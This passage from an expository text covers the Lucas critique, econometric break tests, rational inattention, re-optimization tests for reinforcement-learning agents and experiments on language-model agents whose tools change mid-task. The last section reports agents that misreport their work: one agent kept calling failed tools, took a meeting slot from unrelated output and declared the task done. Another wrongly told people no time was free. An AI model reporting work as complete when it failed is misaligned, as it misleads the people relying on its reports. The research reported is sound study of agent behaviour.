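He then tried the break test on simulated economies in which he already knew the answer. Households and firms in these economies forecast rationally to varying degrees and recognize a new Fed rule as soon as it starts. Each simulated history has 120 quarters under a rule that researchers had estimated for the earlier postwar decades, then 120 under one for the later decades. He generated 5,000 histories for each combination of economy and rules, fitted the backward-looking equations to them, and looked for a break with the *Chow test*, a standard test for a change in coefficients.

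People in the forward-looking economies re-optimize by construction, so a perfect test would detect a break every time. The median detection rate was 6 percent, close to the false alarm rate of about 5 percent that such a test has when nothing has changed. The highest detection rate was 15.8 percent, and it rose to 45 percent when Rudebusch made output about twice as sensitive to interest rates as his estimates suggested.

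These numbers determine how much an observer should learn from a stable equation. Suppose the observer thinks people are as likely to re-optimize as not, and then finds no break. At the median detection rate, the chance of finding no break is 94 percent if people re-optimize and 95 percent if they don't. The observer's probability that people re-optimize should fall from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

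In most of Rudebusch's simulations the coefficients changed little, so a forecaster who kept using the old equation would have lost little accuracy. He limits this finding to rule changes like those of the past, and warns that an equation that remained stable under them may still be unsuitable for studying a rule outside historical experience.

### Breaks hidden by changing noise

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that economists had missed breaks because of a flaw in their tests. A new regime can change the size of an equation's errors as well as its coefficients, but the Chow test uses a single estimate of error size for both periods. If errors were much larger in the first period, that estimate is too high for the second, and the test can miss a discrepancy that would be clear by the second period's standards.

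Lubik and Surico's simulations assume that in the 1970s the central bank raised its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. Under such a rule, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, and expectations of inflation can fulfill themselves, so many paths of the economy are consistent with rational forecasts. Lubik and Surico set the central bank's response at 0.4 in the first period and 1.5 in the second, and changed nothing outside its rule. The variance of the errors fell to about a quarter of its earlier level in the backward-looking output equation, and to less than a fifth in the inflation equation.

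The ordinary Chow test detected the break in the inflation equation in 9 percent of simulations. Allowing for the change in noise raised the rate to 45 percent. For output, the rate rose from 3 percent to 17 percent, so even the better test missed the break most of the time. Roughly doubling the length of the data raised the detection rate for inflation to 78 percent but did not raise it for output.

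They also applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. With the ordinary test they found no break in the output or inflation equations. With the corrected test they found a break in both, and in the equation for the Fed's interest rate. Their best estimates put the interest rate break in the third quarter of 1980, the inflation break in the second quarter of 1981 and the output break in the second quarter of 1983. We would expect this order if people responded to the Fed with a delay. But the dates are only estimates, and a break soon after a regime change may have another cause.

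Rudebusch disagrees with Lubik and Surico partly about how much the Fed's policy rule changed around 1980. Some estimates put the early rule's response to inflation below one. That would have made Rudebusch's simulated economies unstable, so he raised the response to 1.1 and raised the later one in proportion. Lubik and Surico think this removed the most important feature of the change. When they simulated a smaller change, from a response of 1.5 to 2.5, their corrected test detected the break in inflation only 23 percent of the time. So both sets of simulations suggest that researchers will usually miss re-optimization after a moderate regime change.

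### Modest interventions

The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call an intervention *modest* if it is too small to make people revise their view of the regime, so that their behavior stays roughly the same. Lubik and Surico use the term in disputing the conclusion that the Fed's changes were too modest to have a detectable effect on what people did.

Whether an intervention is modest depends on how long it lasts as well as its size. Suppose the Fed's interest rate normally deviates from its rule by about half a point in either direction, independently each quarter. If the rate is a quarter point above the rule this quarter, people have no reason to think anything has changed. If it stays a quarter point above for sixteen quarters, the deviations add up to 4 points, twice the typical size of such a sum (0.5 × √16 = 2 points). Chance would produce a sum at least that far from zero only about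 one time in twenty, so by then people have some reason to suspect a new rule.

Old equations remain useful for modest interventions, because behavior depends on the policy regime that people believe they live under. If people see a rate rise as ordinary variation in policy, they respond as they did to earlier variation, which is well represented in the record. Forecasters can therefore predict the effects of some of the one-off decisions that Lucas thought economists could not evaluate. But whether an intervention is modest depends on how people will interpret it, and a small step may not be modest if the government announces it as the first of many.

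People may also allow for a change before it happens. Rudebusch mentions an argument, dating to Christopher Sims in 1982, that people assign probabilities to a range of possible policy rules and treat an apparent regime change as one more draw from that range. Their existing decision rule then already covers the new situation. An observer would see the Fed change its conduct while people kept responding in the same way, even though they had been optimizing all along.

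### Why a careful agent may ignore news

The break tests show whether behavior changed, but not why people respond strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others. One explanation is that paying attention takes effort. The theory of *rational inattention*, which Sims introduced in 2003, treats attention as something people choose. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes an agent that has access to any information but needs effort to process it, so it attends to what matters most for its decisions and makes mistakes about the rest.

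The simplest case needs only a little calculus. A firm wants its price to match an ideal price, which differs from the usual one by an unpredictable amount with variance σ². The firm can study the market until the variance of its remaining uncertainty is v. Each unit of remaining variance costs it B in lost profit, so B measures the stakes. Each unit of information costs μ. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, reducing it from σ² to v takes ½ ln(σ²/v) units of information, called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The firm therefore chooses v to minimize

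B × v + μ × ½ ln(σ²/v)

Raising v slightly adds B to the loss from mistakes and saves μ/(2v) in information. The two balance when

v = μ/(2B)

This is the amount of uncertainty the firm is willing to accept. If σ² is already lower, the firm gathers no information.

To get from v to the firm's behavior, think of the firm as seeing the ideal price plus some noise. Because of the noise, it moves its own price by only a fraction K of what it sees. The best choice of K leaves a remaining variance of (1 − K)σ², so K = 1 − v/σ². On average, then, the firm passes on this fraction of any piece of news:

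response = 1 − μ/(2Bσ²), or zero when that is negative

With μ = B = 1, the firm tolerates a variance of 0.5, and its response depends on how volatile the market is:

| Variance of the news (σ²) | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.875 |

The firm has the same costs and stakes in all three rows. An economist who studied it in the middle row would find that it passes on half of every shock, and might take this as a measure of how sticky its prices are. If the variance then rose to 4, a shock of 2 would move the firm's price by 1.75 on average, but the economist would have predicted 1. If the variance fell to 0.5, the price would stop moving. The response also changes with the stakes. Doubling B in the middle row raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, and halving B reduces it to zero.

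Measured stickiness is therefore itself a reduced-form relation. In this example the deep parameters are μ and, as long as the regime doesn't affect the stakes, B. An economist who trusts the theory needs only their ratio to forecast the response at any variance, and can get it from one observation of a nonzero response. For example, a response of 0.5 at a variance of 1 implies that μ/(2B) is 0.5. If the observed response is zero, however, the economist learns only that μ/(2B) is at least σ², and can't tell how much more volatile the market must become before the firm starts paying attention.

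The theory has a version for choices between separate options, which fits the purchasing agent that buys from supplier A or supplier B. If the cost of information is again μ per nat, Maćkowiak and colleagues give the probability of buying from A when the true prices are x as

P(A | x) = P(A)·e^(U(A,x)/μ) / [P(A)·e^(U(A,x)/μ) + P(B)·e^(U(B,x)/μ)]

U is the payoff from each option, and P(A) is how often the agent buys from A overall, so past habit enters the formula as a bias. Suppose the agent buys from A 96 percent of the time overall, its payoff is the negative of the price, and today A charges 12 and B charges 11. The agent still buys from A about 90 percent of the time at these prices if μ is 1, but only about 14 percent of the time if μ is 0.2.

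This calculation assumes the agent already expected to face the high price occasionally. If the price of A has risen permanently and the agent realizes it, the 96 percent is also out of date, and the agent has to work out a new P(A). A forecaster therefore has to predict both the choice the agent makes with its existing habits of attention and how it later revises those habits. The record from the old regime helps predict the choice but may be useless for predicting the revision.

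### When the regime changes how closely firms look

Afrouzi and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Rational Inattention and the Phillips Curve*, use this mechanism to explain why US inflation became less closely tied to output after the Volcker years. Firms in their basic model track total spending in the economy because their costs move with it. When the central bank responds more firmly, spending is steadier and firms have less reason to track it. Their prices then respond less to changes in spending, so a given movement in output comes with a smaller movement in inflation, which means the Phillips curve is flatter.

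Their firms look ahead, which adds a step to the simple formula. What a firm learns today is still partly useful tomorrow, so information is an investment, and it loses value faster when spending is volatile. Let q be the variance of each period's change in spending, β the weight that a firm gives to the next period relative to this one, and c the cost of information relative to the stakes (c plays the part of μ/(2B)). The uncertainty v that a firm tolerates is then the positive solution of

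v² + [q − (1 − β)c]·v − c·q = 0

If the firm ignores the future (β = 0), this gives the earlier result, v = c. Once firms have settled into a regime, the slope of the Phillips curve is q/v.

When a central bank becomes more lenient, the equation implies that prices can stop responding to spending for a while and then respond more strongly than before. For illustration, take c = 1 and β = 0.96, and let q rise from 0.01 to 0.04. The tolerated uncertainty rises from 0.116 to 0.2. Firms start the new regime with less uncertainty than they now tolerate, so they stop gathering information. Their uncertainty grows to 0.156 and then to 0.196, and in those two periods prices don't respond to spending at all. In the third period it would reach 0.236, so firms start gathering information again. The slope then settles at 0.2, more than twice its value of about 0.09 under the old regime. An economist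 who looked only at the first two periods would wrongly conclude that the new regime had ended inflation's response to spending.

A change in the other direction takes effect at once. If q falls from 0.04 to 0.01, firms want more information than they have, so they gather it and the slope drops straight to its new level.

To estimate the size of the effect, Afrouzi and Yang fitted a fuller model to American data for 1983–2007, then replaced the Fed's rule with the one they estimated for 1969–1978. They simulated data under each rule and estimated the Phillips curve the way other economists do. Its slope was 1.16 under the early rule and 0.30 under the later one, a fall of about 75 percent. The model also roughly reproduced the greater volatility of inflation and output before Volcker, which they had not used to fit it.

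The 75 percent figure measures what attention could explain in Afrouzi and Yang's model, and they did not observe firms' attention directly. The model's slopes are also far higher than those economists find in real data. Afrouzi and Yang think this may be because economists can't fully separate out the effects of supply shocks. When they used a cruder measure of output that ignores such shocks, the slopes were 0.035 and 0.027, a fall of only about 25 percent. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than its size.

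A forecaster might also wrongly assume that firms update their information at a fixed rate. *Monetary Policy, Endogenous Inattention and the Volatility Trade-off*, by Branch, Carlson and colleagues, starts from a model in which a fixed share of firms update each period and the rest set prices using old information. It then lets firms choose how often to update, weighing the cost of updating against the errors they would otherwise make. The paper describes this as applying the Lucas critique to the rate of information gathering as well as to expectations.

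If firms update their information at a fixed rate, a central bank that puts more weight on steady prices has to accept less steady output. When firms choose the rate, steadier prices let them update less often, which makes the economy less sensitive to shocks. Branch and colleagues show that if information is fairly easy to get, this effect can be strong enough to make both prices and output steadier. An adviser who assumed the old updating rate would then have wrongly predicted less steady output. The trade-off can return if the central bank puts even more weight on steady prices.

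In this model, each firm's best updating rate also depends on how often the others update, because it has to forecast their prices. Someone who measured one firm's updating rate in isolation could therefore misjudge how often it would update in a market where all firms respond to the change together.

Both models suggest that the evidence on breaks depends on how calm the period studied was. If people pay little attention in calm conditions, a long calm period will contain little evidence of re-optimization, and an economist may mistake this for a lasting fact about people. The amount of re-optimization then depends on the regime, like the coefficients Lucas wrote about.

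The theory also assumes that people know how volatile their surroundings are, even when they ignore the details. In Afrouzi and Yang's model, firms recognize a new regime immediately. This is plausible for an *announced change*, which somebody tells the agent about, but less plausible for a *silent change*, which the agent can discover only from results. A firm that has stopped following its market may not notice that the market has become worth following, unless losses draw its attention or it checks occasionally, as with the random trips Right in the Left/Right problem.

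### Agents that choose how much to compute

The formula can also apply to an AI agent. Suppose a purchasing agent can either repeat its last order or spend computing time comparing suppliers, and it chooses by weighing the expected saving against the cost of the computation. Then B is the saving at stake, μ is the price of computing, and σ² is how much the suppliers' prices vary. The agent should respond more to news when B or σ² is higher, and less when μ is higher. A developer who tests it on small orders in a quiet market may see it repeat the same order every week, but it may compare prices carefully when orders are large or prices start to jump. Cheaper computing could also lead it to compare prices more carefully, even if the market doesn't change.

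The exact formula is less likely to carry over, because it assumes a squared loss, bell-shaped uncertainty and a penalty proportional to the information gained. The penalty for computing need not follow that pattern, since an agent might use ten more seconds of calculation and learn nothing.

The theory doesn't apply to the frozen rule, which has no attention to reallocate. Its response stays at zero when σ² rises from 0.5 to 4. In a calm market, an observer can't tell it from an agent that has decided looking isn't worthwhile. The observer can try to distinguish them by raising the stakes or the volatility, telling the agent about the change, and checking whether it starts to look. An agent that starts to look isn't a frozen rule, but the test is inconclusive if it doesn't, because the increase may have been too small to make looking worthwhile.

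An agent can also have a fixed rule for how much to compute. Training might have taught it to think longer about orders with a large total printed at the top, because careful work on them earned more reward. The agent would appear to weigh the benefit of more thought against the computation it takes, as long as the printed total was a good guide to the stakes. If large orders became routine and the costly mistakes moved to small ones, it would still spend more effort on the large ones. A formula that assumes the agent does this weighing would fit its behavior in training but fail after the change, even though the amount of computation varied between orders in both periods.

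## Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents re-optimize

An observer who can experiment on an agent can change its regime rather than wait for it to change. Psychologists have long run such experiments on animals, and reinforcement-learning researchers copied the design for their own systems.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, an animal learns to perform an action to earn a food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the animal while the action is unavailable, and later tests whether the animal still performs the action. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavor of a nutrition drink. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes to drink either that flavor or one it knew only from outside the experiment. The experimenters then counted its presses on a lever that no longer delivered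 anything. Each mouse took both tests, so the experimenters could compare how often the same mouse pressed after drinking each flavor.

A mouse's lever pressing is a *habit* if the mouse presses just as much after drinking its fill of the flavor the lever delivers. If it presses less, the pressing is a *goal-directed action*, because it depends on what the drink is worth to the mouse now. Mice with limited training pressed less. The lever must deliver no drink during the test, because a mouse with a habit could otherwise learn to stop pressing after getting drinks it didn't want, and the experimenters would mistake its habit for a goal-directed action.

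A drop in pressing is easier to interpret than continued pressing. An animal that keeps pressing may have a frozen rule or a cached action value, but a planner with a cached goal would also keep pressing.

The best-known finding is that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining. Adams discovered this, and a long series of studies replicated it, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Later results are less consistent. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports on rats that pressed a lever for alcohol and were tested after 50 training sessions and again after at least 100. As a group, the rats still pressed less when they had just had alcohol, but between the two tests some had become less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive.

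Experimenters also struggle to produce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In one, people learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants, and checked whether they still responded to that wrist's signal. This change was announced, whereas the mice had to discover the drink's new value by drinking it. Long practice alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has stopped re-optimizing.

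### The LoCA setup

The Local Change Adaptation setup, or *LoCA*, applies the same idea to reinforcement-learning programs. Unlike the Left/Right problem, it has many situations between the two outcomes, such as the squares of a grid. van Seijen and colleagues ran it in three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere in the environment until its learning has settled. Reaching T1 earns 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and everything else earns nothing.
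2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts every attempt close to T1, inside a zone that it can enter but not leave. It sees the new reward many times and sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent again trains everywhere, with the new reward in place. At regular intervals the experimenters switch off learning, start the agent about midway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

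An agent that re-optimizes should head for T2 from the beginning of the third phase. If f(i) is the fraction of attempts that reach T2 in the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations, then

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − f(i)) × Δ

Suppose the experimenters evaluate an agent every 1,000 steps and it scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on. Its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps. An agent with zero regret reached T2 on every attempt from the first evaluation, so it had worked out the new behavior before it revisited the places where it had to use it.

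The second phase lasts as long as the agent needs, so an agent can score zero regret even if it has to see the new reward ten thousand times before it adapts.

LoCA is also harder than the Left/Right problem for an agent with a successor representation. Such an agent adapted to the reward change in the Left/Right problem, but it would mostly fail on a LoCA grid, because its stored forecast for a step toward T2 is based on turning around afterward and going to T1, as it did in training.

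### Results from 2020 and 2022

Van Seijen and colleagues compared programs that store action values with programs that learn a map and use it to plan, on a 25-by-4 grid. They also measured how long each took to learn the changed task from scratch, without the first two phases. The table gives both regrets in thousands of training steps.

| Method | Learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
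| Q-learning (cached action values) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa (cached action values) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Full planner | 7.29 | 0 |
| Full planner with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only its current situation | 10.25 | 1.72 |

The slow planner was the worst of the five at learning from scratch, yet it had no LoCA regret. Speed on a single task is therefore a poor guide to whether a program will re-optimize. In another comparison, a program used a model that predicted one, two or five steps ahead. Longer predictions helped it learn from scratch but made it worse at re-optimizing. Its regret from scratch fell from 43.0 to 40.3 to 34.5, while its LoCA regret rose from 1.7 to 24.9 to 34.8, because the longer predictions had the agent's old behavior built into them.

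They then tested the game-playing system MuZero on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With the best settings, its LoCA regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa. MuZero had therefore used some of what it learned in the second phase, but it hadn't learned the new behavior. They also tried PlaNet, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses that model to search for good sequences of actions. PlaNet never learned the original task, so it got no score.

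Wan and colleagues objected to reading the gap between 2.24 and 7.30 as evidence that MuZero comes close to planning. In the third phase the agent sees the whole environment again, and nearly any reinforcement-learning program can then improve, with or without a model. A program may improve quickly because it explores well or has a good internal description of its surroundings. So a regret above zero shows that a program failed to adapt in time, but its size is hard to interpret. The score also depended on where the evaluations started and on the time limit, and in an environment with chance events even a perfect agent could sometimes reach the wrong outcome.

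Their simplified 2022 version has only a yes-or-no result. During the second phase, the agent trains only in the area around T1, but the experimenters evaluate it from starting points all over the environment and compare its average reward with the best achievable. An agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best in both of the first two phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. If it never masters the original task, the test is inconclusive.

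Wan and colleagues compared three map-learning programs on a grid, and two of them failed. Those two mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa, which has no map, kept going to T1 and collected 1 each time. The two programs had learned enough about the change to abandon T1 but not enough to head for T2, so an observer who expected either the old behavior or the new best behavior would have been wrong about both programs.

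Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which uses its learned model to train a decision rule. The systems had to move the tip of a jointed arm onto one of two targets, using only camera images. Both mastered the task in the first phase, but neither adapted in the second.

### How old data outweighs a new observation

Both systems train their model on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences. They need the buffer because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained only on its latest experiences loses what it had learned about everything else. But after the reward changes, the buffer is still full of visits to T1 that gave a reward of 4.

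Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, looked at what DreamerV2's model predicted for T1 at the end of the second phase. With a large buffer the answer was about 2.5, although T1 had paid 1 throughout that phase. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model predicts the average of the rewards it trains on, and a share a of its records of T1 are old, then

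predicted reward at T1 = 4a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1 + 3a

An even mix of old and new records gives a prediction of 2.5. The prediction drops below T2's value of 2 only when a is less than one third, so the agent needs more than two new records for every old one. If it has 10,000 old records of T1, it will keep preferring T1 until it has collected more than 20,000 new ones. This calculation ignores the distances to the two targets. The agent's planning may be faultless throughout, because the error is in the prediction it uses to plan.

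Wan and colleagues tried emptying the buffer of old records at the moment of the change. The model then predicted T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were wrong, because the agent's new records covered only the area around T1. A small buffer has the same effect because it soon discards old records. A large buffer keeps the accurate records that T2's reward is 2 along with the outdated ones that T1's is 4, while a small buffer loses both. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call this the interference-forgetting dilemma.

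The trouble comes from neural networks in particular. Wan and colleagues also built a program with a much simpler model, in which learning about one situation changes the predictions for only a few others. The program needed no buffer of old experiences to train this model, and it adapted on the hill-climbing task. When they replaced the simple model with a neural network, the program did not adapt with any buffer size or other setting they tried.

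### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which records the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record. When theirs already holds enough records from situations near the current one, it deletes the oldest of those before adding the new record. New records of T1 therefore replace old records of T1, while the records of T2 stay in the buffer.

The buffer needs a measure of which situations are near each other. The agent learns this at the start by taking random actions and training a network to give similar codes to situations one action apart. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler program called deep Dyna-Q all adapted with this buffer. On the hill-climbing task, the buffer held about 30,000 records at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, which failed.

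Local forgetting discards an old record only where a newer one can replace it. The forecasters Lucas described also discarded old data when they dropped the years 1929 to 1946, but they chose what to drop by age alone.

The same paper shows that a program can seem adaptive if it is tested only at certain times. On a small grid, deep Dyna-Q with a very large ordinary buffer behaved almost optimally for part of the second phase. By then the buffer held more new records of T1 than old ones, and it still had enough from the rest of the grid. Performance fell again as the records from the rest of the grid became scarce.

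In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model instead. Their agent first sorts situations into groups with similar rewards and gives each group its own *partial model*. It also trains a detector for rewards that don't fit its past experience. When the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, the detector picks up the change, and the agent identifies T1's group, deletes that group's old records and retrains only that part of the model. Such agents adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting. Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time, but a version that shared everything except the reward predictions needed about as much of both as an ordinary agent.

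The partial models still did best when Alver and colleagues made the test harder. In one variant, the rewards are noisy, so a single odd reward no longer proves that something has changed. Another adds a slippery floor around T1 in the second phase, where the agent slips with probability 0.2.

Neither repair shows that an agent can cope with a route change. The slippery floor changes how the agent moves near T1, but T2 is the better target with or without it, and the less computationally demanding version of the partial models freezes its predictions of movement after the change. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that their measure of nearness would become outdated if routes changed, since a blocked door can put two neighboring squares far apart. They also note that the arm in their experiment needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and that longer tasks may require better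 planning as well as a better model. The partial models also benefit from LoCA's rewards, which divide the environment neatly into T1, T2 and everything else.

### Work since 2025

Recent studies have instead examined changes in how the environment works, which are closer to route changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) compares eleven exploration methods on a task with a locked door and a key. After five million steps, the experimenter alters the environment, and performance often drops. The study measures how fast agents learn before the change separately from how fast they recover after it, for the same reason that LoCA was developed.

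An agent can also detect changes itself. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) adds this ability to DreamerV3, the successor of DreamerV2. The agent tracks its model's prediction errors. When they indicate a change, it cuts down the replay buffer so that the model can refit to new data, but it keeps the part of the network that encodes observations so that it doesn't have to relearn this part when only the way things move has changed.

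But discarding old data is not always right, even after a large change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained on their full history with agents trained on a fixed window of recent data, using two simulated walking bodies and two learning algorithms. Which agents did better depended on how the change unfolded over time as well as on its size. If a robot takes on a new payload for good, its earlier records stay wrong. If it picks up and puts down the same load every hour, records from two hours ago may fit better than those from ten minutes ago. Lucas's firms likewise had to judge whether a change in the investment tax credit would last.

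In these three studies, the agent keeps learning in the changed environment, so they measure how fast it recovers once it encounters the change directly. LoCA measures whether what the agent learns about a change in one part of the environment alters what it does in another, so an agent could recover quickly and still fail LoCA.

### Planning without an explicit model

PlaNet and DreamerV2 each learned a model but failed to re-optimize. Conversely, a network can plan even if its designers never gave it a model.

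The evidence comes mainly from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training and that updates an internal memory several times before each move. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from this memory which way the network would later push a box off each square. The probes succeeded, and the pushes they predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

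A probe can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's memory. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the memory to encode the long route. When the route was the player's, the network then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28 to 34 percent after edits in random directions. When the route was a box's, the figures were 56 to 81 percent and 4 to 32 percent. The encoded plans became more accurate when the network was made to wait five moves before acting, as one would expect if it was searching.

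Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each map planned pushes in one direction. Fixed connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, and another route can take over. When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent.

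The connections that extend the routes encode where each push moves a box, so they amount to part of a map of single steps. Model-free training produced this partial map because the puzzles varied, and a stored answer to one puzzle is no use in the next. The network is an example of a fixed mapping that contains a procedure for computing a new decision. In examples from Bush and colleagues, walls appear or disappear during play and the network forms a new plan without any change to its weights.

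The Sokoban agent's training limits its ability to re-plan. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained on 10 by 10 boards. They got it to solve a 40 by 40 puzzle by strengthening its route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, which let it hold longer routes in memory. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) groups the Sokoban work with evidence that a chess network represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead, and calls these findings task-specific and limited in lookahead. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

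The Sokoban network would probably also fail a devaluation test. Its input includes the locations of the targets but not the value of putting a box on one. If its developer froze the weights and then stopped rewarding solved puzzles, the input would stay the same, and the network would keep finding new routes to the same targets. This suggests that the network plans its routes toward a goal that was cached during training.

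## Language-model agents when tools or goals change

A deployed language model's weights stay fixed, so an agent built on one can respond to a change only through its context. The context usually holds a long record of what the agent did before the change. That record may contain evidence of the change, but it also gives the agent a pattern to copy. Researchers have tested which influence is stronger by changing an agent's tools or goal partway through a task.

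### When the working tools change silently

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a card-sorting test from psychology in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The agents had to schedule meetings and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot. All fifteen took the same inputs and had neutral descriptions. Only one group worked at a time, and calling a tool from another group returned only a failure message.

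A full run lasted 90 turns. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways, with A working again, B still working, or C working for the first time. At turn 65, Ye split each continuation that had switched to A or C in three again, but ended the one in which B kept working. That gave nine versions of every run, counting three up to turn 65 and six up to turn 90. The versions in which the working group stayed the same are controls, because an agent can miss the working group even when nothing has changed.

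Ye ran this 16 times with each of four models. The table gives the share of turns 41 to 65 in which the agent didn't call the working group.

| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

All four models did worst when the group that now worked had never worked before. Gemini missed most often, but it also missed 19 percent of the time without any change, so the change added 38 percentage points, about as much as for MiMo.

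MiMo's perfect score when A came back is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks, because MiMo often called A and B together, and an agent that never stopped calling A doesn't have to notice that A works again. MiMo had settled on B before the change to C in only 2 of 16 runs, so most of its failures to switch to C did not come from a habit of calling B. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 runs and Gemini in 10, and when they missed C in those runs, they nearly always went back to B.

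In one transcript, DeepSeek had used only group A from the beginning and ignored both changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from A, noted that everything had failed, took a time slot from the output of a time-zone tool, drafted the email and reported that it was done. It did the same for the next 24 turns. In another transcript, MiMo made eight calls to A and B instead of its usual three, never tried C, and wrote an email saying that no time was available, mistaking a broken tool for a lack of free time in people's calendars. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test in which conditions change mid-task, found similar errors. Models repeated nearly the same call, misjudged why it had failed, or changed their plan without checking that the new plan met the requirements.

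### Why GPT-5.5 scores low

Ye's main measure of accuracy puts GPT-5.5 near the bottom, although it missed the working group least often. Let s be the share of an agent's slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the period after a change. With several changes, accuracy is the product

accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × …

An agent that calls one tool from each group on every turn always reaches the working group, but its s is 1/3, and after two changes its accuracy is 1/9, or 0.11. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. After the change to C, it called all three groups in 51 percent of turns and completed 87 percent of the tasks, but its accuracy was 0.14. DeepSeek's accuracy after the same change was 0.38, but it completed only 66 percent of the tasks.

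The accuracy figure measures how exclusively an agent uses the working group of tools. It helps forecast how many calls the agent will make, but the completion rate is a better guide to whether the work gets done. Calling several groups may be sensible if tools can break without warning, as long as the extra calls use few resources.

How much an agent hedges also depends on how the operator describes the tools. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when they were described as parts of one service, and about one per turn when they were described as rival providers.

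### The capacity to adapt and the disposition to adapt

Ye then added an instruction to the agents' prompt. It told them to reuse the tool that had worked most recently, to switch to another group as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups in the same turn. The accuracy figures below are averages over all nine versions of the run. Missed turns are counted only in the final period of the versions that end with C working.

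| Model | Accuracy, without and with the instruction | Turns that missed C, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 0.18 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.61 → 0.52 |

The instruction doesn't reveal which group works or when it changes. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore notice a failure and find the new group, but without the instruction they often didn't. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) makes the same distinction between an *ability*, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a *disposition*, which is what it does when its abilities are intact.

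GPT-5.5's rise in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates how much better it adapted, because the instruction not to mix groups raises the score even if the agent finds the working group no more often than before. The fall in missed turns from 18 percent to zero is a better measure. The instruction also gives the agent a strategy, and following a stated rule for switching may be easier than thinking of one. The results for MiMo and Gemini are ambiguous, because they may have been unable to switch or may not have followed the instruction.

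Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the gap between what a model can do and what it does. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers estimated its capabilities by separately asking it to work out the height of a single block. If random choices would give a 15 cm tower and the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, a 16.5 cm tower scores 0.5 because it achieves half the possible gain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed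 far below what its capabilities allowed.

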